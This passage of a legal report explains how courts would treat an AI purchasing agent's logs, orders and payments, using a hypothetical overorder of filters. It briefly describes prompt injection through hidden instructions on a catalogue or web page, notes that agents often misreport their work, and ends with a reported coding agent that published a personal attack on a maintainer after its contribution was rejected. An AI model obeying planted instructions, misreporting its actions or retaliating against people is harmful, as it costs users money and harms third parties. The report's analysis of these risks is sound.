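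The method can also indicate only who wrote a passage, not which agents communicated privately, whether an action broke a rule, or whether someone altered the surviving records. Someone has to build the signal into the models' output before the incident, which a firm that rents its model from a provider may be unable to do. An order for 400 filters is probably also too short to carry a usable signal. Nian and colleagues say that recovery can't replace good logging. For Ana's firm, the supplier's record of the order would be far more useful.

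## Using the records as evidence in court

Suppose Ana's firm refuses to pay for the 360 extra filters and the supplier sues. Each side will want to submit a log as evidence, and the other can object on several grounds. It can dispute the log's authenticity by arguing that the file isn't what its owner claims, for example that it isn't the gateway's record of 1 December. It can argue that the log is hearsay because it repeats a statement somebody made outside the courtroom, where nobody could cross-examine them. It can also dispute the log's reliability by arguing that the system behind it doesn't work properly. If these objections fail, the log is admissible, which means only that the judge or jury may consider it. They still decide how much weight to give it, meaning how far they believe it.

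### Authenticity and the editable log

A €20,000 contract dispute would normally be too small for a US federal court, but many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones. Under federal Rule 901, the party offering a record needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. For computer output, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party do this by describing the process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. An engineer could explain how the gateway records each order and show that its entries match suppliers' confirmations.

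Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to provide a written certificate instead of that testimony. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and the certifier usually shows that the copy has the same hash as the original. The other side must get notice and a chance to inspect the record. Ana's firm would probably want both certificates, one explaining how the gateway made the record and one explaining how someone exported it.

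Neither certificate proves that the content is correct. In its May report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, repeats its earlier guidance that an opponent can still object to certified output as unreliable. It also describes the threshold for authenticity as significantly lower than the one for reliability. Rule 901(b)(9) blurs this distinction by mentioning an "accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, reports that an October 2025 memo to the committee considered this problem but cautioned that abolishing the rule could complicate authenticating simple machine output.

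A court can admit a log that someone could have edited, although some vendors of tamper-evident logging tell customers otherwise. In *United States v. Safavian* (2006), a federal judge reasoned that the mere possibility of alteration doesn't justify excluding emails any more than it justifies excluding paper documents. The committee's report cites *United States v. Peterson*, a 2019 appeal in which the defence wanted to demonstrate how easily anyone can fake a text message. The appeal court upheld the trial judge's refusal to allow the demonstration because the defence had not tried to connect it to the messages in the case.

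A supplier who shows only that the firm's administrator could edit the log can argue that it deserves less weight, but will rarely get it excluded. Specific evidence that the log was altered is a greater risk to the firm. If a backup from 2 December shows a cap of €25,000 and the log in court shows €2,500, the judge may exclude the log or the jury may disbelieve it. A hash of the log lodged with a third party on the day of the order would help the firm answer such a challenge, though it would not prove that the recorded cap was right.

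The committee is also drafting a rule for fabrications made with generative AI, which could include an invented log. A party challenging an item would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was fabricated. The party offering the item would then have to prove that it is more likely than not authentic, even if the item had a Rule 902 certificate. The committee sees no need for the rule yet, partly because only fifteen respondents to a survey of federal judges reported dealing with such fakes.

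### Can a machine make a statement?

The federal hearsay rule applies to statements, which it defines as assertions by a person. Output that a machine produces without a person's assertion is therefore generally not hearsay. *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) concerned a Google Earth image with a marker showing where border agents had arrested a man. The appeal court held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed and labelled it automatically from coordinates. A marker placed and labelled by hand would have been a person's assertion.

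The gateway's record contains both kinds of material. The time and the quantity sent came from software. A manager wrote the approval of the €2,500 cap, so the firm needs a hearsay exception to use that entry to prove the approval. Ana's message is easier to use, because an instruction to order 40 filters is not a claim of fact, and the firm would offer it only to show what she asked for.

Rule 803(6), the business-records exception, covers the manager's entry if:

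- someone with knowledge made it, or supplied the information, at or near the time
- the firm kept it in the course of its regular business
- making such records was the firm's regular practice
- a custodian, another qualified witness or a certificate establishes those facts
- the opponent doesn't show that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy.

The judge has to find the first four more likely than not. That standard comes from case law. The evidence committee wants to write it into the text of Rule 104, and the proposed changes to the rule, published in the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026), are open for comment until February 2027.

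A report written after the incident is less likely to qualify under the business records exception. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's statement about a crash as a business record, because the railway had taken it mainly for use in litigation. The gateway's routine entry for the order is more likely to qualify than an account the firm prepares after the supplier has threatened to sue.

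Text that the model wrote does not fit these categories well. Suppose the agent told Ana that it had ordered the filters "as requested". Hearsay is ordinarily defined as a person's assertion, and no person asserted this. The Advisory Committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, takes a different view in his forthcoming article *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*. His abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), identifies a gap where non-experts testify about AI output, such as a police officer repeating ChatGPT's conclusion about who committed a crime.

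Agents often misreport their work, so it matters whether courts treat an agent's message as hearsay. If they did, the firm would struggle to use the message to prove that the order was correct, because the business-records exception depends on information from someone with knowledge. Under the committee's view, the opposing party would have to challenge the message's reliability instead.

### Proposed Rule 707

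Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party can try to avoid those requirements by offering an AI system's conclusion through an employee who only ran the system. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) drafted Rule 707 to prevent this. The version in its December report applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, except the output of simple scientific instruments.

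Critics thought the wording of proposed Rule 707 was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that "machine-generated", taken literally, covers a computer printout. The American Association for Justice, a lawyers' association, also objected in *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026) that the rule reached far beyond machine learning. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported that Andrea Roth of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead.

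In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to cover only artificial intelligence. The new version would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced its output, though in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee chose not to publish it for comment. Its parent body took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, and the proposals published in August omit Rule 707.

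Rule 707 is a draft, so no litigant has to satisfy it. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needs the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

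Even if the draft rule became law, it would probably not cover the gateway's log. A purchasing agent fits the draft's definition of AI, which includes systems that make "decisions influencing real or virtual environments", but both versions apply only where a person would have to qualify as an expert to give the same evidence. Someone who had watched the gateway could testify without any expertise that an order for 400 went out at 10:02. The rule would very likely apply if the firm instead offered an AI monitor's finding that a hidden instruction on the catalogue page had caused the order, because that is a conclusion about cause.

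The committee's note lists what a judge should consider under the draft, including which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A firm relying on a monitor's conclusion would benefit from keeping the monitor's original input and output, since a rerun may produce a different result.

### When the log no longer exists

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic information, such as a log, that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit but lost because it failed to take reasonable steps. If the same information is available elsewhere, the rule provides no remedy. If it isn't, and the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. The judge may impose severe penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party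 or entering judgment against it, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information.

The duty to preserve starts when a party can reasonably expect litigation, which may be too late for an agent's logs. Robinson (2026), in *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny*, reports that sign-in and audit logs in Microsoft's preview service for agent identities expire after seven to 30 days unless the customer sends them elsewhere. With those settings, the firm's logs for 1 December would be gone by the end of the month. If nobody complained until an invoice fell due in January, the firm would probably face no penalty for the loss, but neither side would have the logs as evidence.

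The firm should stop any automatic deletion the day it refuses to pay. The supplier's system could replace a lost record of the quantity ordered, but not a lost record of what the model had read. The rule also applies only to information that once existed, so it doesn't cover a firm's failure to log its spending cap.

### England and the Horizon prosecutions

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as set out in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The Expert Witness Institute says that if the opponent shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on it must prove that it worked. In criminal cases, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 instead required anyone offering computer evidence to show that the system was working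 properly, until its repeal took effect in 2000 (Law Society Gazette, *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*).

The Post Office's Horizon system made that change look like a serious mistake. Horizon kept the accounts of local branches, and when it showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster who ran the branch. There were reportedly more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 (Mayer Brown, 2025). In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that staff at Fujitsu, its supplier, could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

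It is harder to say how much the presumption contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. When the Court of Appeal cleared 39 subpostmasters in 2021, it emphasised the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. But a presumption can do harm without anyone mentioning it, because the prosecution doesn't have to prove that the system works until a defendant finds evidence that it doesn't. Most subpostmasters had no access to the records that could have supplied that evidence.

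Baroness Levitt, the justice minister responding to a proposal to bring back section 69, accepted that the presumption creates "an enormous obstacle for defendants". She urged caution, in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), because criminal courts receive routine evidence such as text messages, emails, medical records and printouts from the driver-licensing agency every day, and having to prove the reliability of each system could bring the courts to a standstill. She saw a stronger case for changing the law where a conviction rests solely or mainly on a computer's evidence.

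Section 69 also gave defendants less protection than its wording suggests. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working properly, although she was not a computer expert. A prosecutor could have offered similar assurances about Horizon.

A later amendment from Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, addressed much of the minister's objection. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), it would have admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, and otherwise required the court to be satisfied that the evidence was reliable. A text message whose content both sides accepted would have needed no proof about the phone. Courts would still have had to decide which challenges were reasonable, and a defendant who can't examine a system may struggle to give reasons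 for a challenge. Baroness Kidron raised this problem in the same debate, asking how people could contest an error without proper access to the system behind it.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, had told the House that the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He added that France, Germany and India all restrict computer evidence more tightly and that their criminal courts still function. The bill became law in May with the presumption still in place. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee made in June, left the parts on expert and hearsay evidence unchanged.

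A reform might not cover all of an agent's log. The Ministry of Justice wanted to include evidence that software generates but exclude evidence that a device only captures or records. Under that distinction, the gateway's copy of Ana's message is a recording, but the model generated the order for 400 and the gateway then recorded it. A defendant accused of placing a fraudulent order through an agent would want the court to examine both the model's choice and the accuracy of the gateway's copy.

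The filter dispute would be a civil case, and Arbuthnot's question about whether reform would extend to civil courts is still unanswered. English civil courts generally admit hearsay, and they can accept a company's records on a certificate signed by one of its officers. The parties would mostly argue about how much weight to give the records, including whether whoever made them had a motive to misrepresent what happened.

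### Legal presumptions in the EU

EU law attaches presumptions to certain security services. The eIDAS Regulation of 2014, amended in 2024, covers electronic identification and trust services such as timestamping. It forbids courts to reject an electronic timestamp, seal or ledger as evidence solely because it is electronic or lacks "qualified" status. Qualified services, whose providers national authorities supervise and list, also give their users a presumption:

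| Qualified service | What the court presumes | What a party must still prove |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp (Article 41) | The date and time are accurate, and the stamped data is unchanged | That the data was true, and that no rival version exists |
| Electronic seal, an organisation's counterpart to a signature (Article 35) | The data is unchanged and came from the organisation named in the seal | Who or what used the seal, and with what authority |
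| Electronic ledger (Article 45k) | The records are unchanged and in their true, unique order | That every relevant event reached the ledger |

If Ana's firm had a qualified timestamp on its log from 1 December, the supplier would need evidence to dispute the date. The firm would still have to prove that Ana had asked for 40. With an ordinary timestamp, the firm could still use the log, but it might have to call a witness to explain why the time was right.

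A ledger is qualified only if one or more qualified providers create and manage it. A public blockchain such as Ethereum doesn't meet that requirement just because its entries are hard to change. A firm that anchors its log on Ethereum can still use the result as evidence, but it can't rely on the presumption for qualified ledgers and has to prove what the anchor shows.

### Offering the filter record

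Under the American rules, the parties would have to deal with each part of the filter record separately:

| Evidence | Likely route into court | What the other side can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's message asking for 40 | Her testimony, or an authenticated copy | Whether the copy is complete |
| The model's proposal and the order sent, both for 400 | Certificate under Rule 902(13) | Whether the agent program passed the proposal on correctly, and whether other orders are missing |
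| The cap and the manager's approval | Business record under Rule 803(6) | Whether the entry predates the order |
| The supplier's order record | The supplier's own certificate | Whether the entry was accurate |
| An analyst's explanation of the extra zero | Expert testimony under Rule 702 | Method, assumptions and other causes |

A records witness for the firm would have to know the gateway well enough to certify:

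- what the gateway records, when it writes each part, and which fields it copies from the agent program
- that it was working normally on 1 December, with details of any outage or clock error
- that the firm makes and keeps these records for every order as a regular practice
- how the firm has checked the entries for accuracy, for example against suppliers' records
- how someone exported the file, and that the hash of the copy matches the original.

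The certificate should not give a reason for the model's choice of 400, which the gateway could not observe. It also should not state that the log is complete unless the firm has tested that. The supplier's lawyer could then ask:

- Who could edit the log or use its signing key, and did any outsider hold a hash of it before the dispute began?
- How many orders in the supplier's system are missing from the firm's log?
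- Who besides the firm can confirm that the cap was €2,500 at 10:02 on 1 December?
- Did the firm keep the catalogue page and everything else the model read?
- What has the firm deleted since the filters arrived?
- Did an AI system write any part of the firm's account of the incident?

The supplier may prefer to rely on the log rather than attack it, because it shows that the firm's own gateway sent an order for 400 filters under a valid credential. The supplier can use the firm's records against it without needing the business-records exception, since hearsay rules don't exclude a party's own statements when its opponent offers them.

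## When an agent's order or payment binds its user

Even with the firm's log in evidence, the supplier can collect the €20,000 only if the order for 400 filters bound the firm. If Ana had placed the order herself, the supplier would rely on the law of agency, which determines when one person can commit another to a contract. That law assumes the agent is a person, but legislatures have reached a similar result for software by treating the program as a tool of whoever uses it.

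### Actual and apparent authority

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US common law that judges often follow, defines agency as a relationship in which the principal shows that it wants the agent to act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent consents. An agent has actual authority if it "reasonably believes", from what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority if something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has authority.

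If the firm had told Ana never to spend more than €2,500, she would have had no actual authority to order 400 filters. But the firm made her its office manager and paid for her earlier orders, so the supplier could argue that she appeared to have authority to buy filters. That argument would be weaker if the supplier's contract with the firm stated the limit, but not if the supplier had never heard of it.

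A program can't consent or hold a reasonable belief, so it can't be an agent in the legal sense. Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, still expects courts to use the same categories when they decide what a deployer authorised. A command or a permission setting could show express authority, and a habit of letting the software do similar jobs could show implied authority. If a business uses an agent to deal with customers, those customers may be able to rely on what it tells them.

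In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against applying agency law directly to software. The law disciplines human agents through incentives and penalties, which don't work on a program. They would instead use agency law to identify problems to prevent, such as an agent exceeding its authority, and solve many of them in the interfaces through which software acts. In the filter case, an ordering API that rejected any order over €2,500 would have helped more than a legal duty of obedience.

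A valid access token doesn't prove legal authority, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI*. An employee who isn't authorized to make purchases may still be able to issue a token for placing orders.

### The order as the firm's own act

Most US states have adopted the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999). Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* lists New York as the only exception. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing them. According to the official comment, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw programs that could learn and act autonomously, and left courts free to adapt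 the definition.

Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was "the act of the person", which includes the act of that person's electronic agent. One of the comment's examples is a firm's computer programmed to order goods when stock reaches a certain level. The supplier can prove in any manner that the order was the firm's act, including by showing that a security procedure identified the firm. The firm can respond with evidence that an intruder sent the order.

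Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or saw the terms. According to the comment, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* follows the model text almost word for word. The firm therefore can't escape the filter order just because nobody there meant to buy 400. It also can't rely on nobody having read the supplier's confirmation, since under section 15 a message counts as received once it reaches the system the recipient uses for such messages.

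The supplier needs to show more than attribution. Under section 9, the effect of the order depends on the surrounding circumstances, including any agreement between the parties, and under section 14, ordinary contract law determines the terms. If the parties have agreed that the firm isn't bound by orders above €2,500 unless a manager confirms them, the supplier can lose a dispute over a larger order that no manager confirmed, even after showing that the firm's tool sent it.

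A user's permission also doesn't oblige the operator of an outside system to deal with the agent. In March 2026 a federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Comet, Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged in to customers' Amazon accounts at their request. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the judge found that Comet probably had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The firm said the case was on appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

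### Errors under section 10

The official comment on section 10 gives an example much like the filter order. A buyer sends an order for 100 widgets, but the buyer's own system changes it to 1,000. The comment calls this a change, but it would be an error if the buyer had typed 1,000 by accident. The outcome depends on which of three rules applies.

The first rule concerns an agreed security procedure for catching mistakes. Suppose the firm and the supplier had agreed to check any order over €2,500 by exchanging a second message. The firm sent its message, with the correct quantity of 40, but the supplier shipped without looking at it. The firm could avoid the order, because it followed the procedure and the supplier would have found the discrepancy by doing the same. The supplier might object that section 10 covers only changes and errors in transmission, and that here the model set the quantity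 at 400 and the gateway sent that number unchanged. The firm could reply that the comment allows for this rule to cover errors that an electronic agent makes.

The second rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system. A shopper who types 12 instead of 2 on a store's website can undo the order if the site offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The shopper must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. A store can't remove this right by contract, but it can use a confirmation screen to give shoppers a chance to correct errors.

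The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads this second rule more broadly, as letting people avoid a shopping agent's purchases if they had no opportunity to correct an error. The text and comment don't support that reading when the mistake is the agent's own, because they limit the rule to errors by individuals and treat an electronic agent's mistake as a system error. Ana asked for 40, so she made no error to correct.

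Under the third rule, the parties' contract and the general law of mistake govern all other cases. In US contract law, a party may be able to cancel a contract because of its own mistake if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and made the deal materially worse for that party. The party must not have taken on the risk of the mistake, and it must show either that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

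The firm's case is weakest on risk, because it gave a language model the power to buy and its gateway stored the spending cap without checking orders against it. A judge could reasonably decide that the firm should bear the consequences. The firm's best evidence would be something that gave the supplier reason to suspect a mistake, such as two years of monthly orders for exactly 40. Its position would be stronger still if the supplier's own catalogue page had contained a hidden instruction for agents to add a zero.

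In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts when both sides of a trade use software. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had led trading programs to exchange ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and B2C2, which had profited, sued. The majority looked at what the programmer of B2C2's software knew or believed when writing it, and found nothing that would justify undoing the trades. Jonathan Mance dissented, and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

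The majority's approach suited programs that always respond to the same input in the same way. It is harder to apply to the filter order, because nobody at the firm or the developer wrote an instruction that produces 400. The supplier's programmer probably never thought about Ana's firm. Under the majority's approach, the supplier could keep the sale even if any employee who saw the order would have queried it. Mance's approach would make the order history much more useful to the firm.

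### The UN model law and unexpected outputs

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template for national legislatures and binds nobody until a country enacts it. Unlike UETA, it expressly covers systems that behave in a "non-deterministic manner". In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own.

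Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they don't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. All three point to Ana's firm, even if the developer hosts the software. The firm can't avoid attribution merely by showing that the result was unexpected, but it keeps any claim it has against the developer.

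An optional provision, Article 8, deals with unexpected actions directly. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the supplier can't rely on the order if both of these conditions hold:

- the firm could not reasonably have expected the action
- the supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the firm did not expect it.

According to the guide, the article covers programming errors, third-party interference, and systems that work as designed but produce a surprising output. The article would therefore cover a model's mistake and an order that an attacker triggered through prompt injection.

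The firm could find it difficult to meet the first condition, which depends on what it could reasonably have expected, because reports of agents making mistakes are easy to find. The supplier could argue that anyone who connects a language model to an ordering system without a working limit should expect a wrong quantity eventually. The firm could answer that it might have expected 41 filters or a duplicate order, but not ten times the quantity in a plain instruction. The guide gives this answer some support. It records the view that an action is unexpected if the party would not have made the contract, or would have made it only on fundamentally different terms. It doesn't specify who has to prove this, and it acknowledges that an AI system's output may be hard to explain or trace.

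The supplier's knowledge of the cap matters under both approaches:

| What the supplier knew or did | UETA and the law of mistake | Article 8, if enacted |
|---|---|---|
| It knew nothing of the cap, and this was the firm's first order | The firm is probably bound | The firm is probably bound |
| It had received orders for exactly 40 every month | The firm can argue mistake, unless it bore the risk | The second condition is arguably met |
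| Its contract with the firm set a €2,500 limit | The firm has a strong case that it never agreed to be bound by larger orders | The contract probably decides the case, and the second condition is met |
| Its catalogue page contained a hidden instruction to agents | The firm has a strong mistake claim | The second condition is met, and the first is easier to meet |

A limit in the contract is much easier to prove than a state of mind. The parties could agree that any order above €2,500 is only a request until a named manager confirms it. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard clauses for automated contracts between businesses. The European Law Institute had not approved the May version. *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated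 contracts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in August 2025 the European Commission was considering voluntary contract terms and use of the UN model law.

The firm's conduct after the delivery can also affect whether it is bound. Under the doctrine of ratification, a principal that knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. The firm should tell the supplier about the mistake as soon as it finds out and leave the extra boxes unopened. Installing 100 of the filters while disputing the bill would make its case much harder.

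### EU payments: approval of an amount and a payee

The supplier invoiced Ana's firm, so the firm could dispute the bill before paying. When an agent pays immediately by card or bank transfer, a customer who disputes the payment has to get the money back, and the first issue is whether the customer authorised it.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires strong customer authentication for most electronic payments that the payer starts. The payer must prove their identity with at least two of three kinds of evidence: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For remote payments, the authentication must also link the payer's approval to a specific amount and payee.

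Under Delegated Regulation 2018/389, the payment provider makes this link by showing the customer the amount and the payee and generating an authentication code that is valid only for those details. A person's approval of an ordinary online payment is therefore much more specific than a general permission to "place orders".

Suppose Ben tells a shopping agent to buy running shoes for up to €100, and it picks a €180 pair. If Ben's bank sends an approval request to his phone, he sees €180 and the shop's name and can refuse. If he has already approved a €100 payment, the agent can't use the code from that approval to pay €180. But if he approves the €180 request without reading it, the bank has good evidence that he authorised the payment.

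The protection is weaker when Ben isn't there to approve. Banks may skip strong authentication for some payments, including many remote payments of up to €30 and payments to businesses on the customer's list of trusted payees. Merchants can also collect later payments under a mandate that the customer authenticated at the start. PSD2 entitles the customer to a refund of such a payment, if they claim it within eight weeks, when the mandate didn't state the exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. This refund right is a useful model for overspending by agents, but it applies only to payments that the payee initiates.

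For other payments, Ben would have to argue that he never authorised the €180. PSD2 requires consent in the form agreed between the customer and the payment provider, so whether a general permission to an agent is enough could depend on his bank's terms. The bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it correctly, and its record that someone used his card or login doesn't necessarily prove that he authorised it. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it, and Ben's share of the loss is usually limited to €50. He could lose that protection through gross negligence, which the bank might allege if he had given the agent his banking password and security codes.

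A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of this law. It covers users' rights and strong authentication (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). Parliament's economic committee backed the agreed text on 5 May (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, but as of 2 November Parliament still had to vote before the text could become law (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The regulation would generally apply 21 months after it enters into force (Arthur Cox, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*). PSD2 will therefore govern agents' payments until late 2028 at the earliest.

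### US payments: the consumer who hands over access

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that that person may no longer make transfers.

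Under the official commentary, if a consumer gives a relative or co-worker access to an account and that person exceeds the authority given, the consumer is fully liable until the bank receives notice. If a court treated a shopping agent the same way, Ben would have to pay for the $180 shoes even though he set a $100 limit.

The analogy isn't exact, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. If the agent is Ben's tool, Ben started the transfer. If the company running the agent started it, the company used access that Ben gave it. His claim fails either way, and if the shoes arrive, the benefit he has received also counts against him. He should tell his bank as well as the agent's operator when he withdraws permission.

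An attack is a harder case. Suppose a hidden instruction on a web page makes Ben's agent send $180 to a criminal. Ben received nothing and never gave the criminal access to his account, so he can argue that the criminal started the transfer through the agent. The bank can answer that the agent used access Ben had supplied. Regulation E was written with people in mind and doesn't resolve this. To support his argument, Ben would need a record of the page the agent read, and his bank won't have one.

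Regulation Z limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a use doesn't count as unauthorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Neither set of consumer protections would help Ana's firm with a bank transfer. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a payment order can bind a business that never authorised it if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

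### A signed mandate in Google's protocol

These rules depend heavily on what the customer approved, and payment companies are designing records to prove it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, uses three kinds of signed mandate. An Intent Mandate records what the user wants and the limits on the agent. A Cart Mandate records the exact items and price, and a Payment Mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved.

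Suppose Ana wants her agent to buy filters while she is away, and the supplier accepts AP2. Under the protocol as Google launched it, the purchase would go like this:

1. Ana asks for 40 filters. The agent shows her its understanding of the request: 40 filters from this supplier, for no more than €2,100 including delivery, by 5 December.
2. She approves the text on her phone, which signs the Intent Mandate with a key stored on the device.
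3. The agent asks the supplier for a cart. The supplier offers 40 filters at €50 each, plus €60 for delivery, and signs the total of €2,060.
4. The software compares the cart with the Intent Mandate. The quantity matches, and €2,060 is €40 below the limit, so the agent can complete a Cart Mandate on Ana's behalf.
5. A Payment Mandate goes to the network and the bank, with a signal that Ana wasn't present. They can use it when they decide whether to approve the payment.

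If the agent had asked for 400 filters, the cart would have come to €20,060, €17,960 over the limit. Any party that held the Intent Mandate and checked it could have rejected the purchase. If nobody checked, the signed limit would still be evidence afterwards. The supplier couldn't easily deny having seen that limit, as it could with the cap in the firm's gateway.

Ana could instead wait for the cart and sign it herself. Her approval would then cover the exact items and total, much as an EU bank's authentication code covers an amount and a payee. Her signature wouldn't automatically satisfy the EU rules, because the bank remains responsible for strong authentication and has to accept the method. She would also have to be available for each purchase.

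### Visa's and Mastercard's schemes

Visa Intelligent Commerce, announced in April 2025, gives an agent a token in place of the customer's card number. The customer authenticates and sets instructions, such as a spending limit, which Visa can compare with a payment request. In October 2025 Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps shops tell approved agents from malicious bots. The agent signs its web request, and the shop checks the signature against the agent's published key. The signature is short-lived and specific to that shop.

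Mastercard Agent Pay, also announced in April 2025, likewise replaces the card number with a token, and requires agents to register before they can pay. In March 2026 Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, a specification for a tamper-resistant record that links the customer's identity, their instructions and the resulting transaction. Each party sees only the part of the record it needs, so a shop could check the order without seeing everything the bank receives.

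The schemes overlap, but they help with different disputes. A signature under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol can show the supplier that a recognised agent sent a request, but not that Ana wanted 40 filters. To prove that, the parties would need the instructions held in Visa Intelligent Commerce. Verifiable Intent keeps the instructions and the result together, which makes it closer to AP2's mandates. Under all of these schemes, the network's dispute rules and the law determine who bears a loss.

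### What a mandate can prove

Signed mandates are most useful for disputes about figures and wording:

| Dispute over the filters | What a signed mandate shows |
|---|---|
| Did the purchase exceed €2,100? | The answer, if the mandate and the final cart both survive |
| Did someone change the cart after the supplier signed it? | The answer, because a change would invalidate the signature |
| Did Ana approve the limit? | That someone used the key on her phone, but not that she read the text |
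| Did the agent buy the filters she meant? | Only as much as the mandate specifies |
| Did a hidden instruction influence the choice? | Nothing, since the mandate doesn't record what the model read |

The fourth dispute is likely to be common. Suppose Ana signs a mandate for "40 filters, up to €2,100", and the agent buys 40 filters for €1,800 that don't fit the firm's ventilation system. The purchase is within every limit she signed, so the supplier has a strong argument that the firm is bound. Ana meant filters that fit but never said so, and the supplier can use the mandate as evidence against her.

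She could have included the model number. For a routine order, adding that detail takes a few seconds and removes the ambiguity. Specifying everything in advance is less practical when the user wants the agent to exercise judgement, as in "book me a pleasant hotel near the conference". The Future of Privacy Forum recommends confirmation prompts and logs of an agent's decisions alongside records of its authority. For the hotel, a prompt showing the actual room and price would be better evidence of what the user accepted than a longer mandate signed before the search began.

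## Who is liable when an agent's call causes harm

If the order for 400 filters binds Ana's firm, the firm owes the supplier €20,000 and will want to know whether anyone else must reimburse it. Other calls harm people who never dealt with the agent's owner. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a coding agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer after its code contribution was rejected. The agent's operator hadn't read the post before it was published.

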